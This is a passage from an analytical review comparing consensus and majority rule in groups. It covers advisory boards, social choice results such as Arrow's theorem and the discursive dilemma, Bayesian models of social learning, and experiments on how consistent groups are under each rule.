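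Mansbridge does not think consensus protects the weaker side in the second case. In a passage Weeks quotes, Mansbridge warns that in larger, divided groups consensus can disadvantage "the shy and those without effective social contacts". Majority rule or a proportional division may protect members' interests more equally. In the Vermont town meetings Mansbridge studied, making decisions face to face increased tension when interests conflicted, which could discourage people from taking part. Several activists told Weeks they had resigned from cleanup boards partly because the experience was too stressful and other members did not respect their positions.

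Mansbridge suggests groups should switch between consensus and majority rule as the level of conflict changes. This seems right in principle, but someone has to decide when a disagreement has become a conflict of interests, and the majority will often be tempted to say so too soon. Weeks suspects the cleanup boards may not be able to manage this flexibility. Still, the distinction between disagreements and conflicts of interests considerably narrows the case for consensus, which is strongest for groups that share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

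### When one member refuses

Seeking consensus need not let one stubborn member block a decision. Resnick accepts that if the Internet Engineering Task Force required full consensus, one person could stop the process by repeatedly saying no. Under rough consensus, an objection has force only because of the reason behind it, so the objector can no longer block a decision once the chair judges that the group has answered that reason.

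This takes power from the objector and gives much of it to the chair. That may be worthwhile when the chair knows the subject and the dispute is technical. It is less reassuring when the dispute is about values, because the chair may find the majority's values more reasonable.

The Hanford board instead relies on degrees of agreement. As Sager and Zakaras describe its rules, the board distinguishes full consensus from two weaker kinds. In the first, some members disagree with a recommendation but can "live with" it. In the second, some have stronger reservations but choose not to "block" it, which many groups call standing aside. If the disagreement is stronger still, the board can publish majority and minority opinions, though it very rarely does so in its formal advice.

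Recording dissent is useful even when nobody blocks the decision. A member who stands aside may have been persuaded that the problem is minor, or may be tired of arguing, and the recommendation looks the same in both cases. A short note of the member's reasons would let the agency tell the difference. It would also make the board look less united, so a board that wants its advice to be influential has an incentive to leave the note out.

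Many groups also use a facilitator, as Fernald's board does. A good one keeps a determined objector from taking over the meeting and draws out quiet members, which partly answers Mansbridge's worry about the shy. Other groups agree in advance to vote if discussion fails. A fallback vote ends the deadlock, but it lets a majority win by waiting, which weakens the pressure to answer objections. Requiring eight votes out of nine would preserve more of that pressure than requiring five.

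These safeguards don't cover every case. A board can publish two opinions when its members disagree, but it has to either sign a letter or not. The safeguards therefore did not help in 2005, when Oregon's refusal kept the Hanford board from signing the joint letter.

### Which arguments can be tested

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to test. Researchers can give each member of a group different facts about a problem with a known answer, assign groups at random to majority or unanimity rule, and count how many of those facts members mention. Some of the majority groups should also have to answer every objection, so that researchers can separate the effect of needing agreement from the effect of having to reply.

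Researchers can also test whether people support what they agreed to, if they compare reactions to the same decision. Otherwise, a unanimous group may be happier simply because it chose something more of its members liked. Observing whether members carry out the decision when it takes their own time or money would be more convincing than asking whether they are satisfied right after the meeting.

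The claim about influence can be only partly tested. Researchers could show officials identical advice, labelled either as unanimous or as the result of a 5 to 4 vote, but officials may behave differently when their own budgets are at stake. Comparing real boards is also difficult, because Weeks found in 2000 that the Department of Energy did not track what happened to recommendations across all its boards. A high adoption rate could also mean that a board asks for little. In 18 per cent of the responses that Sager and Zakaras classified, the department agreed with the Hanford board but said it was already doing what the board wanted.

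The moral part of Sager and Zakaras's case is that the people living near Hanford were entitled to a say in its cleanup. No experiment can settle whether they were, but if so, they need some power to challenge the department, whichever rule their board uses.

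## What it means for a group to be consistent

According to Lawless and colleagues, one drawback of majority rule is that a group is less likely to end up with a consistent worldview. Whether they are right depends on the kind of consistency. A group can contradict itself when it ranks its options, reasons from premises to a verdict, takes risks, answers differently worded versions of the same question, or returns to a question later.

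### Rankings that go round in circles

Suppose three members of a library board must recommend one use for a grant: a new boiler (A), Sunday opening (B) or children's books (C). They rank the options as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer the boiler to Sunday opening, members 1 and 2 prefer Sunday opening to books, and members 2 and 3 prefer books to the boiler. The board's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever option it recommends, two of its three members would prefer a different one.

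This violates *transitivity*, which requires that if a group prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Each member's ranking is transitive, so the contradiction comes only from combining the rankings. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same essay as the jury theorem.

If every ranking is equally likely, three members ranking three options produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 per cent, and nine members do so about 8 per cent of the time. The share grows with the number of members and options. But real preferences are not random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

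Cycles cannot arise on some questions. Suppose the board is choosing whether to close at one, three or five o'clock on Sundays, and each member likes a time less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences cannot cycle in such cases. With an odd number of members, the favourite of the member in the middle beats every other option. Discussion before a vote may prevent some cycles, even if members still disagree, by leading them to see the options as points on a single scale. Results from deliberative polls, in which researchers record people's preferences before and after they discuss an issue, fit this idea.

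A unanimous ranking, which puts x above y only if every member does, never cycles. If all the members prefer A to B and B to C, each of them also prefers A to C, so the group does too. But a unanimous ranking leaves many pairs unranked. In the grant example it ranks no pairs, because the three members don't all agree about any of them. If nine members had random rankings, the chance that they all agreed about a given pair would be 1 in 256.

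The group can't fix this by calling every unranked pair a tie. Suppose one member ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about the other two pairs. If the group treats those pairs as ties, B is as good as C and C is as good as A. Transitivity applies to ties as well, so B should be as good as A, which again contradicts the group's preference for A over B.

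### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The procedures he considered take each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produce a ranking for the group. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

- *Unrestricted domain:* it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
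- *Social ordering:* the group's ranking is always complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's comparison of x and y depends only on how the members compare x and y.

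Arrow's theorem is that, for two or more people and more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five conditions.

Pairwise majority voting gives a result for every pair of options, but those results can form a cycle, so it meets every condition except social ordering. The unanimous ranking also fails only that condition, because it is consistent but leaves pairs unranked when members disagree about them. This comparison holds members' views fixed. A group that seeks consensus hopes to change those views or find a new option that everyone prefers, and Arrow's theorem does not cover how likely it is to succeed.

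Relaxing the ordering condition so that only strict preferences, not ties, must be transitive does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the only procedures that then meet Arrow's other conditions are what he called "liberum veto oligarchies", in which a fixed set of people can settle any comparison by agreeing, and any member of the set can stop the group from strictly preferring an option that member considers worse. The set may be one person, which makes the procedure a dictatorship, or the whole group, as on a board where every member has a veto.

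Some critics deny that a group needs an ordering. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. *Collective agency and positive political theory* describes a related argument by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who holds that individual legislators have intentions but the US Congress does not. If every bill has a majority against it, the procedure determines which majority prevails, and the result does not show what "Congress" wanted.

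Arrow replied that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path the group takes to reach it. Charles Plott later worked out what this means. In the grant example, suppose the board first votes on A against B and on B against C, and then votes between the two winners. A and B win the first votes, and A then beats B. If the board instead starts with A against C and B against C, C and B win, and B then beats C. The members' opinions haven't changed, but whoever sets the agenda can change the result. That is a practical reason to worry about cycles, even if Buchanan was right that groups don't have to be rational in the way people are.

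### Three judges and two premises

Groups also have to give reasons, and majority voting can make a group's reasons contradict its conclusion. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant carried it out.

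| Judge | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers cannot all be true. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on liability.

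Kornhauser and Sager's problem is known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the same thing can happen without a legal doctrine, and called it the discursive dilemma. For example, different majorities of experts may accept that carbon dioxide will pass some level, accept that the temperature will rise by a given amount if it does, and deny that the temperature will rise by that amount. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) insists that the two are separate problems, because the paradox concerns the choice between two ways of reaching a verdict and the dilemma is a contradiction among the group's judgments.

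Here consistency means that everything the group accepts could be true together. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge p, q, and "p and q", where p and q are independent of each other. No procedure can then do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments
- always produce consistent and complete group judgments
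- treat all members alike
- decide every proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition.

Majority voting fails only because its results may be inconsistent.

If the court accepts only what all three judges accept, it cannot contradict itself, because each judge's views are consistent and include everything the court accepts. In this case, however, the judges do not all agree about the contract, the action or liability, so the court accepts nothing and has no verdict.

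A group can avoid contradictions of this kind without requiring unanimity. When the largest irreducible contradiction involves three propositions, as here, the group can accept only propositions backed by more than two-thirds of its members. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, so the group could accept three contradictory propositions only if some member accepted all three. With nine judges, a proposition would need seven votes, although this rule will also leave some questions open.

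Unanimity guarantees consistency only if the group treats unsettled questions as open. Suppose all nine members of a library board agree that either the boiler or the wiring caused a power cut, but five blame the boiler and four blame the wiring. If the board answers every question by recording any claim that lacks unanimous support as false, it will contradict itself, reporting that the boiler didn't cause the power cut, that the wiring didn't cause it, and that one of them did.

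### Choices between lotteries

Economists often test consistency with gambles. One basic condition is that nobody should choose a lottery when another available lottery *stochastically dominates* it. Lottery B stochastically dominates lottery A if, for every amount of money, B gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount it gives a higher chance.

Baillon and colleagues used pairs of lotteries that depended on the roll of a 20-sided die. In one pair, the payoffs line up like this:

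| Sides of the die | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | €0 | €0 |
| 1 | €5 | €5 |
| 2 | €5 | €10 |
| 1 | €30 | €35 |
| 4 | €35 | €35 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it. Most people do, and on any question that most people get right, a majority vote without discussion makes a group less likely than an individual to choose the wrong answer, which here is A. Requiring unanimity makes this mistake even rarer, but the group then often chooses neither option.

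Expected utility theory is more demanding. It assumes that a person attaches a value, u, to each possible result, weights each value by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people violate it. In one pair used by Baillon and colleagues, the options were:

| Choice | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
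| First | €8 for certain | €25 with a 20% chance, €8 with 60%, nothing with 20% |
| Second | €8 with a 40% chance, otherwise nothing | €25 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |

If u(0) is set at zero, a person should take the safe option in the first choice when

u(8) > 0.2u(25) + 0.6u(8)

Subtracting 0.6u(8) from both sides gives 0.4u(8) > 0.2u(25), which is the condition for taking the safe option in the second choice. The theory therefore requires the same answer both times. Many people take the certain €8 and then gamble in the second choice, perhaps because certainty itself appeals to them. This is called the *common consequence* version of the Allais paradox, because the two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share in 60 per cent of cases.

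In the *common ratio* version, every chance of winning in the second choice is a quarter of what it was in the first. In one pair, people first chose between €18 for certain and a chance p of €24.50, then between a 25 per cent chance of €18 and a chance p/4 of €24.50. Dividing both sides of a comparison by four cannot reverse it, so the theory again requires the same answer both times. Many people again switch from safe to risky.

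Baillon and colleagues treat dominance as a generally accepted test of rationality but count the Allais tasks as judgmental. This seems right, because someone who picks the dominated lottery has probably misread it, while someone who accepts a lower expected payoff for certainty may just dislike uncertainty.

Majority voting can make a group inconsistent even when most of its members are consistent, as in the investment club described earlier, which switched from safe to risky. It can also conceal members' inconsistency. Baillon and colleagues consider a population in which 40 per cent choose safe twice, 30 per cent switch from safe to risky and 30 per cent switch from risky to safe. The 60 per cent who switch violate expected utility theory, yet 56.8 per cent of randomly drawn groups of three would choose safe twice by majority. A group's consistency is therefore poor evidence of its members'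 consistency. Under unanimity, a group that decides both questions is consistent if and only if its members are, because they must all have made the same pair of choices.

### Wording and timing

A group should also make the same choice however someone describes the options. If d and d′ describe the same options, and C(d) is what the group chooses under description d, this condition requires C(d) = C(d′).

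The dominance task shows how easily the description of a choice can affect what people choose. Participants saw the amounts €0, €35, €30 and €5 for lottery A, and €5, €10, €35 and €0 for lottery B, spread over the numbers on the die rather than lined up as in the table above. Someone who ignored the probabilities might think A was better, because it offers €30 where B offers €10. A group that chose A from that display and B from the table would be inconsistent, because both displays show the same chances of the same payments.

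The counting rule can create the same problem even when nobody misreads anything. Under unanimity, the library board's 5 to 4 split left the default in place. For a new branch, the wording of the motion may set that default. If it does, a motion to open on Sundays fails and leaves the branch closed, while a motion to close fails and leaves it open. A unanimity rule with a default does not treat the options alike. Under majority rule, the branch opens either way. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds to a change of vote in the right direction, so that one switched vote breaks a tie.

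To be consistent over time, a group must give the same answer when it returns to a question with the same information and opinions. A majority cycle can prevent this. If the board with the grant starts with the boiler, a motion to switch to books passes. At the next meeting a motion to switch to Sunday opening passes, and at the one after that the board goes back to the boiler, even though nobody has changed their mind.

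If every change needed unanimous support, the board would never return to an option it had abandoned, because each change would make every member happier. But it would stay with whichever option it started with. A group can also stay consistent by promising to respect its earlier decisions, but then the order of the questions can determine the outcome. If the three judges first agree by majority that the contract forbade the action and that the defendant did it, they must then find the defendant liable. If they first vote against liability and then agree that the contract forbade the action, they must conclude that the defendant didn't do it, although two of them think otherwise.

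A board that reverses itself because it has learned something new isn't inconsistent in this sense. A reversal after half its members have been replaced isn't necessarily a fault either, since the new members may disagree with the old ones.

### Rational agents who learn from each other

These definitions concern a group's choices or judgments. Some researchers instead ask how rational individuals would behave if they could watch each other choose. Mann (2018), in *Collective decision making by rational individuals*, models animals or people who choose one after another between two options, A and B. The model's assumptions matter because Lawless later cited it as an account of rational consensus.

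The agents are identical, and each option has the same value for every agent. Let x be the value of A minus the value of B. The agents don't know x, but they all start with the belief that it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent then receives a private signal, Δ, which equals x plus random noise with standard deviation ν. Agents see what earlier agents chose, and in what order, but not their signals. Each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses A if its expected value of x is above zero.

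The first agent has only its own signal, so it chooses A when Δ₁ is positive. If it does, the second agent can infer that Δ₁ was positive but not how large it was. For any given x, the probability of a positive signal is Φ(x/ν), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second agent's belief about x is therefore proportional to

φ((Δ₂ − x)/ν) × Φ(x/ν) × φ(x)

where φ is the normal bell curve. The first factor comes from the second agent's own signal, the second from the first agent's choice, and the third from the belief they both started with.

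With ν = 1, the second agent follows the first in choosing A unless its own signal is below about −0.84. If the options are equally good, it follows about 80 per cent of the time. Copying is rational here because the first agent's choice is evidence about which option is better.

Rational agents don't simply follow the majority, however. If several agents choose B and then one chooses A, the last agent must have had a signal strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices. The next agent knows that it would have made the same choice with that signal, so it should lean towards A before considering its own signal. In Mann's calculations with equally good options, the next agent is more likely than not to choose A, no matter how many agents chose B before.

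Mann also simulated conflicting information in groups of ten. Each agent's signal came from one of two distributions, one favouring A and the other favouring B, and Mann moved them further apart to increase the conflict. The degree of consensus, measured as the difference between the numbers choosing A and B divided by ten, fell as the conflict grew. With enough conflict, each agent followed its own signal, and the group agreed no more than if its members had tossed coins, which gives an average score of about 0.25. Consensus fell abruptly when the signals were very reliable, but started lower and declined gradually when they were noisier.

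These agents disagree about the facts but want the same thing. *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences* (Mann, 2020) distinguishes this from a conflict of preferences. An animal trained to look for food near red markings and one trained to look near blue ones can learn from each other, because both want food. A vegetarian and a committed meat-eater, however, can sensibly ignore each other's restaurant choices, even if they have read the same reviews.

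In the later model, the weight of another agent's choice relative to one's own signal is

ρε / √(1 + ε² − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' preferences and ε is the usual level of noise. When ε = 1, the weight is 1 for identical preferences, 0.38 for a correlation of 0.5, and zero for unrelated preferences. If agents can keep revising their choices after seeing everyone else's, those with identical preferences must eventually agree completely. Agents with different preferences may go on disagreeing, however rational they are. This is close to Mansbridge's distinction between groups with shared interests and groups whose interests conflict.

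### Does rationality favour consensus?

Lawless attributes three assumptions to rational choice theory:

1. Individuals can determine reality well enough if their decisions are consistent, and observers can infer their preferences from their behaviour.
2. Trained observers can recognise consistent behaviour and see through deception, and when their data converge they can agree on a forecast of what a group will decide.
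3. Any consensus that a group reaches should produce its best decisions.

Lawless argues against each of them. People's beliefs may not match their behaviour, as when people with alcoholism deny that they drink too much. Forecasters trained by the psychologist Philip Tetlock failed to predict the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. People's choices in a game with others also differ from what their questionnaire answers would suggest. The first and third points are reasonable warnings against inferring too much from stated preferences. Two missed forecasts are weak evidence about the value of training forecasters, because trained forecasters can be right more often than others and still miss close votes.

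Standard rational choice theory needs none of these assumptions. It requires a person's preferences to be complete and transitive and, for choices under risk, to satisfy conditions such as those tested in the Allais tasks. A person with false beliefs can meet all these requirements, and a group can reach a consensus without meeting any of them.

Lawless cites Mann (2018) in support of the third assumption. Rational agents in Mann's model do often make the same choice, but they aren't seeking consensus. They don't discuss anything, they have no collective decision to make, and each is free to choose differently. Their agreement is a by-product of learning from one another. If anything, the model resembles a roll-call vote, because agents see earlier choices but not the reasons for them, whereas members of a consensus-seeking board can explain their reasons.

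The quotation that Lawless presents as Mann's conclusion also combines two passages. The first half, which says that rational decision-making is consistent with observed collective behaviour, is from Mann's abstract. The second half, about "a strong preference for an option chosen by others", is from the introduction, where Mann summarises earlier studies of insects, fish, birds and mammals. Mann's own finding about the most recent choice is a reason not to just count how many others have chosen an option.

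Lawless then takes the result on conflict to mean that "conflict disables rational choice". In the simulations, conflict reduces agreement, but every agent remains perfectly rational. The result therefore counts against equating rationality with consensus, which Lawless wanted to criticise. But it doesn't support majority rule, because the model doesn't include a vote.

Lawless and colleagues also use Arrow's theorem against consensus rules. They write that there is no rational way to combine preferences into a single collective decision when the preferences "number three or more", and infer that consensus rules prevent recommendations for concrete action. However, the theorem requires at least three options but only two people. More importantly, it applies to every procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, including pairwise majority voting, and Shepsle uses it against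 Congress, which votes by majority.

A board that votes only on whether to adopt one fixed recommendation has two options, so the theorem does not apply. Once someone proposes an amendment, the board has at least three options: the original text, the amended text and no recommendation. Majority preferences can then cycle on any of the cleanup boards.

A better argument for Lawless's conclusion is that when members continue to disagree, the only statements they all accept may be too general to guide action. This follows from the incompleteness of unanimous judgments and doesn't require Arrow's theorem. But discussion might give members something concrete to agree on, so field evidence is needed to determine whether boards that seek consensus actually produce vaguer advice.

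### Consistent but wrong

Judgments are consistent when they fit together, even if they are false. If all three judges mistakenly believe that the defendant signed the contract, they can reason correctly from that belief to the wrong verdict. Lawless makes a similar point about deception, noting that confidential informants protect themselves by behaving as they always have, so an observer who looks only for consistency will trust them.

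Agreement can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose two of Mann's agents have ν = 1, and A is better than B by the average difference between options in their environment. An agent relying on its own signal is right about 79 per cent of the time. If both decide independently, they agree on the wrong option 4.5 per cent of the time. If the second sees the first's choice, its accuracy rises to about 85 per cent, but the chance that both are wrong rises to 11 per cent, so their agreement is less informative. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* identifies another drawback, which is that agents who want to keep benefiting from a group's knowledge make less accurate decisions in the meantime.

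A unanimous decision can rest on beliefs that contradict one another. Philosophers call this *spurious unanimity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. If each puts his chance at 80 per cent, at least one is badly mistaken, and once they agree on the facts they may no longer both want to fight.

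Members of a committee can agree on a decision for conflicting reasons. One member of a library board may support Sunday opening because she expects crowds, and another because he expects an empty building where staff can catalogue books. The vote is unanimous and the minutes contain no contradiction, but the board has no shared idea of how many staff to schedule.

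## Experiments on consistency under each rule

Researchers can test how a voting rule affects consistency by giving people similar choices alone and in groups and counting the contradictions. Baillon and colleagues tested both majority and unanimity rule this way in the same experiment. Most other studies included only one of these rules or measured something closer to accuracy.

### Three stages

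Baillon and colleagues divided 156 students in Rotterdam into 52 groups of three. Everyone chose between lotteries alone in the first stage and again in the third. The second stage varied:

- In 21 *majority groups*, members talked and then each marked a lottery. The group received the lottery with at least two marks.
- In 18 *unanimity groups*, members talked and then all three had to mark the same lottery, or the choice would pay nothing.
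- In 13 *control groups*, members kept choosing alone, without talking.

The control groups show how much people improve with practice. Counting each group's first-stage choices as votes shows what a majority would have chosen without discussion. The third stage shows whether members changed their minds or merely went along with the group.

The table gives the percentage of answers that broke each condition. In the two Allais tasks, breaking the condition means switching between the safe and the risky option.

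| Task and group | Alone, first stage | First-stage choices counted as votes | Second stage | Alone, third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance, control | 57 | 66 | 51 | 44 |
| Stochastic dominance, majority | 57 | 58 | 36 | 38 |
| Stochastic dominance, unanimity | 69 | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| Common ratio, control | 43 | 49 | 43 | 41 |
| Common ratio, majority | 50 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Common ratio, unanimity | 53 | 67 | 61 | 55 |
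| Common consequence, control | 45 | 54 | 35 | 38 |
| Common consequence, majority | 51 | 55 | 48 | 52 |
| Common consequence, unanimity | 53 | 64 | 35 | 53 |

### How voting amplifies a common mistake

The display in the dominance task hid the better lottery so well that most participants initially chose the worse one. In the unanimity groups, 68.5 per cent of first-stage choices were wrong. If three such people vote without talking, the majority is wrong when all three are wrong or exactly two are:

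0.685³ + 3 × 0.685² × 0.315 ≈ 0.32 + 0.44 = 0.76

The vote therefore raises the error rate from 68.5 to about 76 per cent, even though no individual has become worse at judging lotteries. Baillon and colleagues found a rate of 78 per cent when they counted the actual first-stage choices. With nine voters, the error rate would be about 88 per cent.

Groups that talked did much better than this. Baillon and colleagues credit both aggregation and communication for the improvement over individuals, but their figures suggest that communication was responsible. Counting votes alone would have left the majority groups about as consistent as individuals and made the unanimity groups less consistent. Members also kept most of the improvement when they chose alone again, which they could not have done if they had merely been outvoted.

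Recordings of the discussions suggest that it helped when someone argued, in effect, that one lottery dominated the other, which happened in nearly 40 per cent of the groups. These groups chose the better lottery more often, and their members continued to do so when deciding alone. Groups in which nobody made the argument did no better than the control groups. However, the experimenters did not control which groups heard it, and in the majority treatment, members of the groups that used it had already done better in the first stage. Some of the difference may therefore be due to more able members.

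It is hard to say which rule helped more. Violations fell by 21 percentage points in the majority groups and 17 in the unanimity groups, but by 22 and 27 points respectively when compared with the counted votes. The unanimity groups also started with more errors to correct. Between the first and third stages, members of both kinds of group improved by about 19 points, compared with 13 for the control groups, so the lasting benefit was about 6 points under either rule.

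The two treatments also overlapped. In the majority groups, all three members marked the same lottery in 69 per cent of decisions, even though two marks were enough. People who can talk freely may look for agreement even when the rule does not require it.

An earlier experiment with mathematical problems, which Baillon and colleagues summarise, suggests that the effect of the rule might depend on members' initial answers. Majority groups did slightly better overall, but when every member had started with a wrong answer, groups that had to be unanimous were more likely to find the right one.

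### More Allais violations in groups

Discussion had much less effect in the common ratio task, where every chance of winning in the second choice is a quarter of what it was in the first. Among members of the majority groups, 66 per cent of first-stage answers were safe in the first choice and 62 per cent were risky in the second. In randomly drawn groups of three, majority voting would increase these shares to about 74 and 67 per cent. Such groups would therefore tend to switch from safe to risky, like the investment club described earlier.

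The real groups' choices roughly matched the predictions from the counted votes. Violations rose from 50 to 58 per cent in the majority groups and from 53 to 61 per cent in the unanimity groups, then mostly fell back when members chose alone. Unanimity makes a group exactly as consistent as the votes its members cast, but members can vote differently in a group than they would alone. Here they seem to have agreed to choices that did not match their own tastes.

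In the common consequence task, the usual Allais pattern hardly appeared: only 5 per cent of first-stage answers switched from safe to risky, while 45 per cent switched the other way, which surprised Baillon and colleagues. Violations then fell in all three treatments, including the control groups. They fell most under unanimity, where the share of groups choosing the risky option twice rose to 63 per cent, but that fall disappeared when members chose alone. With only 18 unanimity groups, the difference between unanimity and the counted votes could have been due to chance. Groups therefore violated expected utility theory more than individuals did in the common ratio task, but not in the common consequence task.

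### Coherence and attitudes to risk

In *How groups reach agreement in risky choices*, Zhang and Casari (2009) tested a simpler form of consistency. They gave 120 students at Purdue University 15 choices between a certain 50 tokens and a gamble to win 150. The chance of winning began at zero and rose by 5 percentage points with each choice. A consistent person takes the certain tokens at first and switches to the gamble at most once, since anyone who accepts a 40 per cent chance should also accept a 45 per cent chance.

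When choosing alone, 87.5 per cent of the students were coherent. They then formed groups of three, wrote down individual proposals and exchanged messages for two minutes. They earned nothing on a choice unless they agreed unanimously. The initial proposals were coherent 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the groups' choices. When members' proposals differed, the minority's proposal won 18.9 per cent of the time, and it was more likely to win if it was closer to what would pay most on average.

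Unanimity may have contributed little to the improvement. If all three members are coherent, a majority vote is coherent too, because it switches to the gamble when the second member does. Majority voting can also correct one member's mistake if the other two agree. Zhang and Casari did not include groups that decided by majority, so their experiment can't show which rule is better at removing such mistakes.

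Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2015), in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment*, compared the two rules but measured attitudes to risk. Sixty students in Nancy made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, once alone and once in groups of three whose members changed after every choice. They could see each other's choices but not talk. Half decided by majority, while the other half needed unanimity and had up to five rounds to reach it.

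Students in the unanimity treatment made an average of 4.97 safe choices in groups, against 5.80 under majority rule. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would make four. The unanimity students were also less cautious when choosing alone, with 5.40 safe choices against 5.93. Since the treatments differed by 0.53 even without a voting rule, the 0.83 gap in groups may come partly from which students were in each treatment. Brunette and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found the opposite, that unanimity made people more cautious.

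They repeated the comparison with ambiguous lotteries, whose exact probabilities the students did not know. The students avoided ambiguity slightly more under majority rule, choosing the lottery with known probabilities 5.63 times out of ten, compared with 5.20 under unanimity, but this difference could have been due to chance. Neither result is about consistency in the sense of expected utility theory, which allows people to be cautious or bold as long as each person's choices fit together.

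### Groups told to collaborate

Other research compares groups whose members must all agree with groups in which one member decides. In *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* (Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin, 2013), 617 first-year students at a Dutch university answered ten questions alone and then again in 176 small groups. In the 91 "collaborative" groups, members discussed the questions and all had to agree on each answer. In the 85 "consultative" groups, members could not discuss the questions with each other. They gave their views to a randomly chosen leader, who decided.

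"Collaborative" here means consensus by discussion, which is close to a unanimity rule because every member must agree. Curşeu and colleagues describe no formal vote and no default if agreement fails. Their experiment compared consensus with a leader's decision, so it cannot show whether consensus works better than majority rule. The two conditions also differed in both who decided and whether members could talk, and either difference could explain the results.

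The questions came from research on common errors of judgment. One asked which of two programmes would be more effective against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another asked whether the lottery numbers 1 to 6 were less likely to win than a more random-looking set. Groups scored a point on each of these questions if they answered that the two options were equal. A group's "rationality" was its total score out of ten.

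Groups averaged 5.13 points, compared with 4.38 for their members alone. Curşeu and colleagues compared each group's score with its members' average and with its best member's score. After adjustment for differences in group size, composition and members' own scores, the collaborative groups did about 0.7 points better than the consultative groups on both measures. But both kinds of group scored lower on average than their best member. Everyone had already seen the questions, and no comparison group answered them twice alone, so practice may explain some of the gain over the members' average.

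This score measures accuracy, which Curşeu and colleagues deliberately chose over consistency. A group that always prefers to save 200 people for certain, however the question is worded, is perfectly consistent but gets no points for it.

A later experiment, reported in *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making* (Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2016), came closer to testing consistency. It again compared collaborative and consultative groups, using 233 professionals with project management experience. Four tasks tested whether groups chose differently when the same outcomes were described as gains or losses, and the wording affected the collaborative groups less.

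Six other tasks tested *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing a failing project because of what one has already invested in it. Past investment is the same whether the project continues or stops, so it should not affect the decision. The collaborative groups escalated more when they had invested money, but less when they had invested time. Reaching agreement may therefore reduce one bias and strengthen another.

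In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014), Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues compared a collaborative rule with one that told groups to find their best member and improve on that person's answer. Students ranked objects by how useful they would be after a plane crash in northern Canada, and the experimenters compared their rankings with an expert's. Under the collaborative rule, every member had to agree on the rank of each object. Among 48 groups in Romania, performance was about equal under the two rules, and on average groups did not beat their best member under either.

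In a second experiment, 79 Dutch groups ranked equipment for surviving on the moon. Some received the best-member rule indirectly, by reading about how ants find food and devising a rule of their own. These groups beat their best members by an average of 3.05 points, against 1.38 for groups told to collaborate, but the difference was not statistically significant. These scores also measure accuracy rather than consistency.

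### Consistency over time

Groups can also contradict themselves about when they want something. Suppose one board member values money a month away at 50 per cent of money now, another values it at 90 per cent, and each applies the same rate to every further month. An adviser who adds up their valuations has to choose between €100 now and €140 in a month:

- €100 now is worth 100 + 100 = 200.
- €140 in a month is worth 70 + 126 = 196.

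The adviser takes the €100. If both payments move a month further away, the €100 is worth 50 + 90 = 140 and the €140 is worth 35 + 113.4 = 148.4, so the adviser plans to wait for the €140. A month later, the adviser will want to take the €100 after all, even though both members have been consistent.

Voting on the two payments does not create this problem. The first member always prefers the €100 and the second always prefers to wait, so moving both dates changes neither vote. If members are consistent, a group choosing between two dated payments will be too, whether it requires a majority or unanimity.

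Real people are less consistent. For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon brought 60 people to a laboratory in Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. In the first session, participants named the amount in four weeks that would be worth as much to them as €100 in eight weeks. In the second, they answered again for the same two dates, but the earlier payment was now due the next day. Dividing a person's first answer by their second gives 1 if the answer has not changed.

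Participants also made these decisions in 12 groups of five, with €500 to share. They didn't discuss their reasons. In each of four straw polls, every member proposed an amount and then saw what the others had proposed. They then voted, and the median of the five amounts became the group's decision. By Black's result, this is a form of majority rule if members prefer amounts closer to their own.

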